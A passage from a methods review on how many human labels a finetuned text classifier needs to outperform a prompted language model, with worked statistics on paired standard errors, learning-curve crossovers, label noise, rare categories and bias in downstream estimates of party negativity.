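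For rare concepts, the number of positives matters as much as the number of labels. If 3 per cent of posts are fear appeals, a random training set of 100 contains about three of them, and a test set of 500 about 15. Overall error and accuracy are then uninformative, so the researcher should plot F1 for the positives and label a much larger test set.

### Comparing models on the same texts

Suppose the prompted model mislabels 100 of 500 test texts and the finetuned model mislabels 80, a difference of 0.04 in error. If the two models had labelled separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be 0.024, and luck could easily explain the gap. But they labelled the same texts. If they share 60 errors, 40 texts defeated only the prompted model and 20 defeated only the finetuned one. With p₁ = 0.08 and p₂ = 0.04 for those two shares and N = 500,

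SE = √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / N)

which is 0.015. The difference is now 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this gain in precision as "free", since it requires no extra labels.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives a rule of thumb from more than 100,000 pairs of language models. The standard error of the paired difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. For an error rate of 0.20 on 500 texts, that standard error is 0.018, so a gap below about 0.035 could be chance. A finetuned encoder and a prompted model may share fewer errors than two language models do. Among the tweets that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera examined, a finetuned RoBERTa correctly labelled most of those that every prompted set-up got wrong. The rule may therefore understate the standard error when an encoder is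 compared with a prompted model, and it is safer to calculate the paired standard error directly.

Iqbal and colleagues apply pairing to the whole curve. At each training size, they resample both the training runs and the test texts 10,000 times to get an interval for the difference between the two models. They define the crossover as the smallest size at which the entire interval favours the finetuned model. They report it as a range between two tested sizes, since the sizes in between were not tested, or as "not reached". The crossover also depends on the test set, because with few test texts the interval is wide and the finetuned model needs a large lead to count as ahead.

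### The arithmetic of the crossover

Researchers often describe these curves with a power law:

error(n) = a + b × n^(−c)

n is the number of training labels, a is the plateau, b sets how much extra error the model has with few labels, and c sets how fast that extra error shrinks. This example uses the invented values a = 0.15, b = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Training labels | Error | Fall in error from the next 100 labels |
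| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.029 |
| 400 | 0.200 | 0.005 |
| 1,600 | 0.175 | 0.0007 |
| 6,400 | 0.1625 | 0.0001 |

With c = 0.5, four times as many labels halve the distance to the plateau. Setting the curve equal to a prompted model's error e and solving for n gives the crossover point:

n* = (b / (e − a))^(1/c)

With the values above, the crossover is at 1 / (e − 0.15)² labels. The finetuned model needs 400 labels to overtake a prompted model with an error of 0.20, about 1,100 if the error is 0.18, and 10,000 if it is 0.16. It never overtakes a prompted model with an error of 0.15 or less.

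Even a small improvement from rewording the prompt can therefore move the crossover a long way. On the Senate tweets, GPT-4o disagreed with the coder on about 7 per cent of texts with one version of the prompt and about 13 per cent with another. A published crossover point depends on the prompt the researchers used.

Sampling error in the test set has a similar effect. With 500 test texts, an error of 0.20 has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 0.018. The crossover would be at about 220 labels if the prompted model's true error were one standard error higher, and at about 970 if it were one standard error lower. The 95 per cent interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from roughly 140 to 4,500 labels, so the estimate of 400 is very imprecise. With 2,000 test texts, the range for one standard error narrows to about 290 to 590. Extra labels may be more useful in the test set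 than for adding another training size to the curve.

This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the finetuned curve. On the other hand, a test sample that happens to be hard usually raises both models' errors, so their crossing point moves less than the calculation suggests. Resampling the test texts and training runs together, as Iqbal and colleagues do, accounts for both effects.

### Fitting a real curve

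Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured a training-set-size curve for Laya, a typed decision model built on an encoder. Laya answered questions about short messages, such as which department should handle one. A language model wrote the messages and their labels, so the results are weak evidence about human labels, but they illustrate how easy it is to misread a curve. The test set had 1,065 messages.

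| Training rows | Runs | Mean accuracy | Points gained per 100 extra rows (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 143 | 1 | 74.3% | |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6% | 0.3 |
| 564 | 2 | 79.8% | 1.8 |
| 987 | 1 | 82.7% | 0.7 |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8% | 0.5 |
| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0% | 0.3 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9% | 0.0 |

A team that stopped at 281 rows would have seen almost no gain from doubling its data and might have concluded that the model had plateaued, but the next doubling added five points. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a similar case, an encoder trained to find 17 kinds of personal information in text. Its F1 score was 0.868 with both 500 and 1,000 examples, then rose to 0.910 with 2,000 and 0.921 with 5,000.

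Khan and Misri fitted a power law to their seven data points and got a plateau of 99.9 per cent accuracy. They do not believe this figure, because a second language model disagreed with 3.5 per cent of the test labels and some of those labels are presumably wrong. The curve fitted almost as well when they fixed the plateau at 94, 96 or 98 per cent, so seven data points were too few to determine it. The fit was more useful for estimating the slope near the data, which matters more than the plateau to a researcher deciding whether to pay for another batch of labels. It implied that 100 more rows would add about 0.11 percentage points of accuracy, and that gaining two percentage points would take twice as many rows.

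The power law is an assumption. Viering and Loog call it only "a good candidate", because other formulas, such as exponentials, fit some data better and performance sometimes falls with more data. Lucca's smaller model sorted emails by type with 78.5 per cent accuracy after training on 400 labels and 74.1 per cent after 587. No power law would have predicted this drop, though it is about six of the 135 test emails and may be noise.

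Researchers can also use a fitted curve to forecast how many labels they will need. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, tested this on sentences about smoking from hospital records and on simulated waveforms. They fitted the curve to the smallest training sets, giving more weight to the larger of these, and predicted accuracy at the remaining sizes. Between 80 and 560 labels were enough to bring the typical forecast error below one percentage point. But they averaged every point over 100 runs of a simple classifier, so someone with three runs of an encoder per size will get a noisier curve and a worse forecast.

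### What a prompt is worth in labels

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, express the value of a prompt as a number of training labels. They finetuned RoBERTa in two ways. The usual way adds a new layer that turns the model's output into a label. In the other, the researcher adds a written question with a blank to each text, and the model learns to fill the blank with a word such as "yes" or "no". This gives two rising accuracy curves. The prompt's worth is the horizontal gap between them, averaged over the accuracy levels that both curves reach:

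worth = (1 / (y₂ − y₁)) × ∫ [n_layer(y) − n_prompt(y)] dy, from y₁ to y₂

Here n(y) is the number of labels a method needs to reach accuracy y. Suppose the method with the extra layer needs 300 labels to reach 70 per cent and 900 to reach 80 per cent, while the method with the question needs 100 and 500. The gap grows from 200 to 400 labels, so with straight lines between the points, the prompt saves an average of 300 labels over this range.

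On MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 labels. On RTE, a much smaller dataset for a similar task, it was worth 282. The difference is probably partly because the larger dataset let the comparison reach the flat part of the curve, where a small gain in accuracy requires thousands of labels. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt was worth −424 labels, meaning it did harm. When Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names on MNLI, the prompt kept nearly all of its advantage.

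Both methods change the model's weights, so these figures are not crossover points for a model that labels text from instructions alone. The curves are also smoother than most researchers' would be, because Le Scao and Rush ran each experiment four times and, for each training-set size, plotted the best result at that size or any smaller one. For a prompted model with fixed weights, the number of labels a prompt is worth is the crossover point itself, which is 400 for a prompt with an error of 0.20 on the invented curve above.

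### Counting every label

That figure is fair only if the researchers used no labels to write the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many "few-shot" results relied on large labelled sets that researchers used to choose the prompt but did not count. They tested nine GPT-family models on completing statements of fact, with five examples in the prompt and up to 16 candidate prompts per type of fact. Prompts chosen using only those five examples scored on average 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt.

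The gap may be slightly too large, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its score on the test examples. The models are also old, and newer ones may depend less on the choice of prompt. Any label that influences a decision still counts toward the total, whether the decision is about the prompt, the model or when to stop training, so Perez and colleagues would compare a prompt tuned on 200 labels with a classifier that also gets 200.

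Here is an invented budget for two approaches to the same task.

| Use of the labels | Few-shot prompted model | Finetuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 5, inside the prompt | 400 |
| Prompt development: reading errors and rewording | 100 | 0 |
| Validation: choosing the model, settings or final version | 100 | 100 |
| Testing | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 705 | 1,000 |

Finetuning uses 80 times as many training labels as prompting, but the total label counts differ by less than half. A researcher could also have used the prompted model's 205 non-test labels for finetuning, with 164 for training and 41 for validation. On the invented curve, that gives an error of about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for the prompt, so the prompt does better when both methods get this many labels. Labels from prompt development can later join the training set but, as Fang and colleagues insist, they cannot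 serve as test labels.

Iqbal and colleagues tested how much uncounted validation labels affect finetuning results. Their main curves used a separate validation set of roughly 500 to 3,000 labels at every training size, which is unrealistic for someone with 100 labels. They reran everything with a fifth of each budget held out for validation. At 100 labels, DeBERTa's macro F1 on financial news fell from 0.64 to 0.51. DeBERTa's crossover ranges stayed the same on all five datasets, but for a finetuned generative model, one crossover range moved earlier and another disappeared. Uncounted validation labels therefore distort a curve most at the smallest training sizes.

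### Noisy labels and the plateau

Errors in the test labels raise the plateau for every model. In a task with two categories, suppose the coders got a share r of the test labels wrong at random. A model whose true error is e then has a measured error of

r + e × (1 − 2r)

If r is 0.10, a measured plateau of 0.15 means a true error of about 0.06, and a prompted model measured at 0.20 has a true error of 0.125. The crossover stays at 400 labels because the same formula applies to both models. However, the measured gap between them is a fifth smaller than the true one, so detecting it takes more test texts. If the finetuned model has learned the coders' systematic errors, those errors count as correct and the measured crossover comes at too few labels.

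For subjective concepts, the limit may be severe. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses annotators' disagreement about emotion to estimate a ceiling on accuracy, and corrects for the bias from having only a few labels per text. Fear appeals probably have a similar ceiling, so a flat curve may mean that the codebook needs work rather than that the model has failed.

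The effect of errors in the training labels seems to depend on their number and kind. Khan and Misri found no detectable loss when they replaced a tenth of the training labels at random, and a loss of 3.4 points when they replaced a fifth. The loss was 7.4 points when they replaced a fifth and the wrong label was always the option most easily confused with the right one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the direction is plausible, and tired or poorly briefed coders tend to confuse similar categories.

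More training data can make up for random labelling errors. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) shows this for images, though the required training set grows with the noise. Noise can also slow learning. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022), mislabelling 5 per cent of the training images raised the error curve and flattened it, so each additional image helped less.

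### Cost, small corpora and ageing baselines

The strongest practical objection to a curve is the extra computing it takes. It needs no more labels than its largest training set, because the smaller sets are drawn from that set. Le Scao and Rush trained 1,892 models at a little under an hour each on one graphics processor. At that rate, six sizes with five runs each would take about a day, which is manageable for an encoder, but a large generative model would need more computing. Khan and Misri ran only 15 of 35 possible experiments for lack of time, so several sizes in their table have a single run.

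Curves are harder to build from small corpora. Lucca had 722 emails and kept 135 for testing, which gave intervals about 15 points wide. Those intervals were wider than any difference between the finetuned models and a simple classifier in sorting emails by type. Cross-validation, which uses each text in the test set once, would make better use of so few texts. But if a corpus has 2,000 posts, a curve up to 800 labels with a test set of 500 leaves only 700 posts for the best model to label, and coders could label those too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend combining the labels of several prompted models when labelled data are scarce, because that requires less human annotation.

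The line for the prompted model also goes out of date quickly. Šuppa and Kopčan tried one new typed decision model in place of the methods used in 24 published papers. Without any training, it matched the papers' own methods on some test sets, but it fell short on all five with more than 300 possible labels. The finetuned curve can still be used when a new model comes out. The researcher can run the new model on the old test set, draw a new line and read off the new crossover point without collecting any more labels. A paper that reported only one comparison has no curve to reuse in this way. Rerunning works best if the test labels have stayed private, since published labels may be in later models' training data.

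### When one comparison is enough

A researcher who already has 3,000 labelled texts and no money for more needs to know only which method works better with 3,000. One comparison at that size is enough, provided the researcher finetunes the model several times and compares the two methods' errors text by text on the same test set. If the finetuned model is clearly worse with 3,000 labels, it will rarely be better with fewer, so smaller sizes are not worth testing.

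A curve is also unnecessary if a prompted model already meets the researcher's standard for the analysis on a test set large enough to measure performance reliably. A finetuned model might do better with enough training data, but the study doesn't need the improvement.

If finetuning clearly performs best at the largest training-set size, that is enough to choose a method for that corpus. The next team, which has no labels yet, needs the curve to decide whether to pay for 300 or 3,000.

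## How many labels finetuning needs to beat prompting

In published classification studies, finetuning needs from under 100 to more than 14,939 labels to beat prompting. Much of this spread comes from differences in how strong the prompted baselines were.

### The first curves on political text

In *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024) finetuned models on 50 to 1,500 labels for 11 tasks, such as judging a text's relevance, stance or framing, and compared them with zero-shot GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The texts were tweets and news articles about content moderation (how platforms remove or flag posts) and tweets by members of the US Congress.

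Finetuning GPT-3.5 on just 50 labels raised its accuracy by 15.7 per cent on average, and 100 labels raised it by 19.1 per cent. FLAN-T5 XL, an open model, gained 7.7 and 12.4 per cent from the same numbers of labels. Open models needed about 250 labels to come close to zero-shot GPT-3.5, and LLaMA-1 got worse at first on some tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore recommend 50 training labels for GPT-3.5 and 250 for an open model.

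Those recommendations rest on small test sets of 100 to 559 texts, and the scores count only texts on which two trained annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. The recommendations also include labelling 250 to 500 texts, half for training and half for testing. With 125 test texts and 80 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent confidence interval has a margin of about seven points either way, nearly as large as FLAN-T5 XL's gain from its first 50 labels.

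*Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (Wang, Qu and Ye, 2024) compares finetuning with prompting on five tasks. The finetuned model was the encoder RoBERTa-large, trained on 200, 500 and 1,000 labels. The prompted model was GPT-4o, given zero, one or two examples per category. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for RoBERTa.

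| Task | Categories | RoBERTa, 200 labels | RoBERTa, 500 labels | RoBERTa, 1,000 labels | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, best few-shot | Crossover against the best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone of economic news | 2 | 71.1 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.8 | A tie at 1,000 |
| Topic of party manifestos | 8 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 200 or fewer |
| Topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches | 8 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 61.7 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 200 or fewer |
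| Type of COVID-19 policy | 20 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 71.3 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Topic of State of the Union speeches | 22 | 47.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 50.9 | 59.0 | Not reached |

The test sets had only 300 texts, or 382 for economic news, so a gap of less than about five points could be chance. RoBERTa clearly leads on the New Zealand speeches from 200 labels onward, but the two methods are practically tied on economic news at every size. RoBERTa also used 300 validation labels at every size, so training on 200 labels required 500 in total, compared with 40 for the two-shot prompt on the COVID-19 policies.

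Wang and colleagues also calculate when finetuning becomes cheaper than prompting. Training on 1,000 labels took eight and a half minutes on a processor rented at $1.20 an hour, or about 17 cents. Labelling with zero-shot GPT-4o cost more than this beyond 150 to 200 texts. They leave out the cost of the training labels. Gilardi and colleagues' figures imply that crowd-worker labels cost roughly nine cents each, or $90 for 1,000. For that money, GPT-4o-mini could have labelled about ten million of the parliamentarians' tweets in Hartman and Törnberg's study. The cost of computing is therefore a weak reason to finetune today. The stronger reasons are accuracy, privacy and keeping a fixed model.

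### The same model, two baselines

Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024), in *Rethinking Scale*, sorted questions asked in the European Parliament into 19 policy areas. ChatGPT-4 got 36.6 per cent right with a single zero-shot prompt. Asking it about each policy area in turn, then having it choose among its candidates, raised accuracy to 75.8 per cent with 20 requests per question. LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, scored 74.8 per cent after finetuning on 1,272 labels and 74.2 per cent after 1,962.

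The finetuned model overtook the single prompt somewhere below 1,272 labels, but it had not overtaken the 20 requests at 1,962. The two training runs had different test sets, of 424 and 654 questions, so the lack of improvement between them is only weak evidence of a plateau. A plateau near 75 per cent would be plausible, though, because trained coders who labelled the same 134 questions reached a kappa of only about 0.66.

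In their second task, Carammia and colleagues had models suggest subject categories for research datasets in Harvard's Dataverse archive. Finetuned LLaMA-2 7B needed 5,000 labels to match the prompted 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, at about 85 per cent. With 76,110 labels it reached 94.6 per cent. The scoring was lenient, since a model could suggest three categories and needed only one to be right.

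One political science study compared models with human coders rather than measuring how many labels finetuning needs. Experts labelled paragraphs of interest groups' statements on US trade policy, separating informative signals, such as predictions of a policy's effects, from associative ones, such as appeals to ideology. Careful zero-shot prompting matched a single lightly trained coder but fell short of groups of coders and of experts. The best finetuned generative models matched or exceeded the coders' combined votes and also beat a finetuned RoBERTa. When a concept requires expert knowledge, finetuning on expert labels may therefore let a model replace a panel of coders rather than a single coder.

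### Crossover points against a typed decision model

Iqbal and colleagues measured the most detailed curves. Their baseline was Jev, TypeSafe's typed decision model, used without any labels. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, on up to six sizes from 100 to 5,000 labels and then on the full training set. They also finetuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open generative model with four billion parameters, on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. They trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so the job fits on a single 12-gigabyte graphics card. The simplest trained model was a logistic regression on word counts.

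| Task | Categories | Jev's macro F1 | DeBERTa overtakes Jev at | Qwen3.5-4B overtakes Jev at | Word-count model overtakes Jev at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, offensive or neither | 3 | 0.51 | 100–250 labels | 100 or fewer | 500–1,000 |
| Tone of financial news | 3 | 0.75 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer | Not reached |
| Type of question | 6 | 0.92 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 | Not reached |
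| Request to a home assistant | 64 | 0.91 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 | Not reached |
| Request to a virtual assistant | 150 | 0.98 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely | Not reached |

The 500–2,500 ranges are wide partly because Qwen was tested at only three training-set sizes. In the last row, its 0.4-point lead over Jev at 2,500 labels is too small to rely on, and it disappeared when Iqbal and colleagues counted the validation labels toward the same budget.

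On the two assistant datasets, every system chose among 18 to 22 options that always included the right answer. In practice, an earlier step would have to find the right group of options. When Iqbal and colleagues added an automatic step of this kind, every system lost five to six points of accuracy, which changes the absolute scores more than the ranking. The last two rows therefore do not measure accuracy in choosing among all 64 or 150 categories.

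A finetuned model can overtake Jev and still be weak. With 250 labels on hate speech, DeBERTa was 8.9 points ahead, which puts its macro F1 at about 0.60. With all 15,330 labels it reached about 0.70. A researcher who stopped labelling at the crossover point would have missed most of the possible improvement.

Iqbal and colleagues did not test the leading generative models, which might have beaten Jev on hate speech and raised the number of labels finetuning needs to beat prompting. On the other hand, these public test sets could have been in Jev's training data, which would have inflated its scores and made the measured number of labels too high.

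### What 500 labels buy

Šuppa and Kopčan tested Jev against the methods of 24 published papers on 46 English test sets. With a prompt written from each paper's own definitions, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12. It did so against all eight methods that had not learned from the paper's own labels, but against only four of the 38 that had. The result is good evidence that a typed decision model can replace an older zero-shot tool, but poor evidence that it can replace a classifier trained for the task.

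They then gave several methods the same 500 training labels on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. Their yardstick is the share of the gap that each method closes:

share closed = (new score − Jev's score from the prompt alone) / (paper's score − Jev's score from the prompt alone)

For stance in tweets, Jev scored 60.7 from the prompt alone and the paper's method scored 81.2. An encoder trained on the 500 labels scored 69.8, which closes 9.1 points, or 44 per cent, of the 20.5-point gap. The table gives medians over the 13 tasks.

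| Method | Share of the gap closed | Tasks on which it reached the paper's method | Typical cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | 23% | 0 | $0.04 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | 3 | $1.66 |
| Finetuned encoder | 59% | 3 | 0.37 hours of a graphics processor |
| Finetuned Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 | 1.03 hours of a graphics processor |

Optimising the questions leaves Jev's weights unchanged. A language model writes many alternative questions about the text, Jev answers them, and a small logistic regression learns from the labels how to combine the answers. The search keeps the questions whose answers best separate the categories. Some questions also include eight labelled examples that resemble the text.

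Each method except the simple adjustment of probabilities also used 376 to 1,000 validation labels, bringing its total to between 876 and 1,500. The simple adjustment needed 400 labels in all. Šuppa and Kopčan developed the search on eight of the tasks, including their test texts, which could have inflated its results. But the median on the other five tasks, which they added afterwards by a fixed rule, was also 72 per cent.

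The 97 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B comes from one training run per task. It is still the most impressive figure in the table, because the papers' own methods were trained on their full training sets. But some of the comparisons are inexact. With one exception, the methods trained on 500 labels beat a paper's own method only where Šuppa and Kopčan had to reconstruct the test set or its inputs.

Testing one training size can show whether that size is above or below a task's crossover point, but not where the point is. Šuppa and Kopčan report separate scores for the eight tasks they chose for their large gaps. On seven of these, the encoder trained on 500 labels beat Jev with a plain prompt. On the eighth, ordering events in news stories, training was unstable and the encoder scored 30.8 against Jev's 54.4.

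The encoder's lead mostly disappeared against Jev with optimised questions. Pooled over 12 of the 13 tasks, excluding the unstable one, the two were equivalent to within two points. A crossover measured against a plain prompt can therefore come from the labels as much as from finetuning, since the prompted model gets no labels. If both sides use the same labels, an encoder may have no advantage at 500 labels while a larger finetuned model still does.

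### Unstated conventions

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. On 18, it was an annotation convention that is not clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150.

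Conventions like this reduce the number of labels finetuning needs to beat prompting, because they handicap the prompted model and a finetuned model can learn them from examples. A researcher who knows the convention can also write it into the prompt without collecting labels. When Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences stating conventions, the score rose by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 for the full set of optimised questions. Unstated conventions therefore explain only a modest part of the gain from labels. The causes are also somewhat uncertain, because a language model drafted them and an author who checked them agreed only moderately often (kappa = 0.67).

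They could not predict from a paper's description whether its labels would be plain enough for a prompt, so a pilot is the only reliable test. Jev had no trouble with some datasets that had long guidelines, but struggled with many that had none.

The pilot could also check how closely the model's average probabilities match the real share of each category. Iqbal and colleagues made this comparison for Jev on each dataset. On the hate-speech data, the three typed decision models they tested put 44 to 58 per cent of their probability on hate speech, while annotators had given that label to 31 per cent of posts. Jev put 23 per cent of its probability in the wrong categories on hate speech, 18 per cent on financial news, 6 per cent on question types, and 5 and 1 per cent on the two assistant datasets. DeBERTa's crossovers come in the same order, with the earliest on the dataset where Jev's mismatch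 was largest.

Five datasets are too few to establish a general rule, but comparing a prompted model with human coders takes only a small random sample that people have coded. If the model labels 45 per cent of the sample as attacks and the coders label 30 per cent, they are probably defining attacks differently. The first remedy to try is a clearer definition. If that fails, a few hundred training labels may fix the problem.

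### The number of categories

In Iqbal and colleagues' data, the crossover also comes later when there are more categories. One reason is that the same number of labels gives each category fewer examples. With 2,500 labels, each category gets about 833 examples if there are three categories, but about 17 if there are 150. With 100 labels, 50 of the 150 categories had no examples, and DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev.

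Qwen3.5-4B was only 2.6 points behind Jev at the same training-set size. At 2,500 labels, Qwen was 0.4 points ahead of Jev and DeBERTa was 17.2 points behind. Unlike DeBERTa, which is an encoder, Qwen is a generative model that takes the names and descriptions of the options as input, so it can use them before it has been trained on any labels. With many categories, the choice of model to finetune can therefore matter more than another thousand labels.

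The five political tasks of Wang and colleagues do not fit this pattern. RoBERTa overtook GPT-4o with the fewest labels on the two eight-category tasks and only tied with it on the two-category task. GPT-4o was least accurate on the eight-category tasks, at under 50 per cent, so RoBERTa had plenty of room to improve on it. GPT-4o's best score on the State of the Union speeches was also low, at 59 per cent, but with 22 categories RoBERTa had very few examples of each. Immigration and technology each made up about 1 per cent of those texts, or about ten in a training set of 1,000. The number of categories seems to matter mainly because more categories leave fewer examples of each, and poor results from prompting can outweigh this effect.

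### Rare categories

In the hate-speech data, 31 per cent of posts were hate speech, so the 100 to 250 labels that DeBERTa needed included about 31 to 77 hateful posts. If 3 per cent of campaign posts are fear appeals, a random sample would need roughly 1,000 to 2,600 posts to contain as many fear appeals. This estimate is rough, since fear appeals may be easier or harder to learn than hate speech, but it shows why a crossover of 250 labels from a balanced dataset can mislead someone who studies a rare concept.

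Researchers can find positives faster by having people label the posts that a prompted model flags. The training set then contains far too many positives, and the finetuned model's probabilities come out too high for the real corpus. A standard correction, which Iqbal and colleagues use, multiplies each category's probability by its share in the corpus divided by its share in the training set, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

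corrected P(y) = P(y) × q(y) / π(y), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all categories

Here π(y) is the share of category y in the training set and q(y) is its share in the corpus. Suppose fear appeals make up half of the training posts but 3 per cent of the corpus, and the model gives a post a 0.80 probability of being a fear appeal. Multiplying each category's probability by q(y)/π(y) gives 0.80 × 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.048 for fear appeals and 0.20 × 0.97 / 0.5 = 0.388 for other posts. Dividing the first by their sum gives a corrected probability of 0.048 / 0.436, or 0.11, so the post is probably not a fear appeal.

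The correction assumes that the fear appeals in the training set resemble those in the corpus. That may not hold for flagged posts if the prompted model misses most positives, as GPT-4o-mini did on the European Parliament posts. Adding a random sample of unflagged posts reduces the problem, although most of those labels will be negative.

The share of positives can also change after training, for instance when an election becomes more hostile. Iqbal and colleagues simulated this by redrawing test sets with different shares of positives. With a fixed confidence cut-off on the hate-speech data, Jev's error rate among accepted posts barely changed on average, but it rose by 22 points in the worst of 200 simulated changes. A researcher comparing campaigns should therefore hand-code some texts from each one.

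### Training on labels made by models

If human labeling is the main expense, a model could supply the labels. Carammia and colleagues propose a workflow in which several models label each text and the researcher pools their suggestions. People then remove the labels that do not apply, and the researcher trains a smaller open model on the corrected data. Carammia and colleagues argue that people find it easier to reject a wrong label than to pick the right ones from a long list, and base this on general findings in psychology, such as people's sensitivity to errors.

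They used the workflow to label tweets for 46 aspects of well-being, such as life satisfaction or a sense of purpose, a task with no existing human labels. ChatGPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA-2 labelled 10,000 tweets, and students checked 4,581 of them. After training on 2,404 of these, LLaMA-2 7B matched or beat ChatGPT-4 on the remaining 2,177. The finetuned model can run on a university's own machines, which matters for an archive of ten billion tweets.

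The test is weaker than it looks because the reference labels came from the same workflow. If all four models overlooked an aspect of a tweet, the students had nothing to reject, and the omission counted as correct. Reviewers may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have chosen themselves. A sample that people label without seeing any suggestions would reveal both problems.

The training labels also limit how well a finetuned model can perform. A model finetuned on a prompted model's unchecked labels learns to imitate the prompted model. It can average out the random mistakes, but it will learn the systematic ones. A training-set-size curve scored on model-made labels, like Khan and Misri's, shows only how many rows it takes to reproduce the labelling model's judgements. Only human test labels can show whether the finetuned model is better than the prompted one.

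Synthetic examples can also reflect a different definition of a category than the annotators used. The developers of Nimble-9B, a typed decision model, trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-9B on 2,676 synthetic examples. Iqbal and colleagues found that this training lowered macro F1 on financial news by 12 points. Qwen recognised 64 per cent of the neutral sentences and Nimble only 36 per cent, mostly because Nimble labelled more of them positive. The synthetic examples may reflect a looser idea of good news than the annotators had, though Iqbal and colleagues said they could not check this. On the same dataset, 100 human-labelled sentences were enough for a finetuned Qwen3.5-4B to beat Jev by 8.5 points.

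Model-made labels therefore suit categories that the labelling model already handles well. Finetuning on them makes a cheaper or more permanent copy of that model, and human labels are needed only for a sound test. Where the codebook has its own rules for a category, a few hundred labels from people who know those rules are likely to be more useful than thousands from a model that applies them poorly.

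### Negativity and fear

The curves in the tables above cover tone, topic, hate speech and other categories, but not negative campaigning or fear appeals. Šuppa and Kopčan included the immigration-fear data in their zero-shot comparison, but not among the 13 tasks on which they trained models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested typed decision models on social-science annotation, but according to Iqbal and colleagues they did not compare them with a trained classifier, so their study cannot show how many labels finetuning needs to beat prompting. Licht and colleagues' curves for negativity and fear measure training-set size in paired comparisons, which are used to produce graded scores, so those sizes do not apply to yes-or-no labels.

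Two datasets from the earlier comparisons point to opposite answers for negativity. On the 2018 Senate tweets, GPT-4o with a good prompt agreed with the coder about as well as another coder would have. Finetuning could therefore bring almost no measurable improvement, so collecting training labels would probably be a waste.

Finetuning has much more room to improve on prompting with the European Parliament posts, since GPT-4o-mini missed most of the negative ones, but negative posts are scarce. Setting aside 500 of the British posts for testing would leave about 49 negative posts for training and only 16 for testing. All twelve countries together have 961 negative posts out of about 16,000, enough to train a multilingual encoder and still test it properly. However, each country had its own coder, so the encoder would also learn any differences in how strictly the coders applied the codebook.

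Fear appeals are probably both hard to define and rare. The codebook's line between describing a threat and exploiting it is hard to put into words, so a prompted model may do badly, which favours finetuning. Their rarity favours prompting, because a random sample will contain few positives to train on. A researcher with no labels could code 500 random posts, test two or three prompts on them and count the positives. If there are only 15, that is too few for either training or a precise test, and it would be better to use the next labels to find more positives before finetuning.

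## Errors in the labels and the conclusions drawn from them

Researchers usually label texts to answer a broader question, such as whether one party attacks more than another or whether attacks increase as election day approaches. Figures computed from the labels are called downstream estimates, and their accuracy depends on which texts the model gets wrong as well as on how many.

Suppose party A is truly negative in 40 per cent of its messages and party B in 20 per cent. The model's sensitivity (another name for recall) is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of non-negative messages that it labels correctly, is 0.95. Then

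measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

For party A this gives 0.36 + 0.03, or 39 per cent, and for party B 0.18 + 0.04, or 22 per cent. The measured gap is 17 points instead of 20. When the error rates are the same for both parties, the measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. The researcher understates the difference but gets its direction right.

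Now suppose that the model has a lower specificity for party B alone, perhaps because it mistakes B's blunt style for attacks.

| Specificity for party B | Measured share, A | Measured share, B | Measured gap | Accuracy, if both send equally many messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 39% | 22% | 17 points | 93.5% |
| 0.85 | 39% | 30% | 9 points | 89.5% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 38% | 1 point | 85.5% |

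A model that is almost 90 per cent accurate can therefore hide more than half of the difference. It can also produce a difference where none exists. If both parties were negative in 20 per cent of their messages, specificities of 0.95 and 0.85 would produce measured shares of 22 and 30 per cent. With 1,000 messages per party, that gap is about four standard errors wide and would be significant on any standard test. Collecting more messages makes the problem worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Errors could realistically differ between parties, since Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that changing only the party name in a statement shifted models' labels.

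### Errors in a regression

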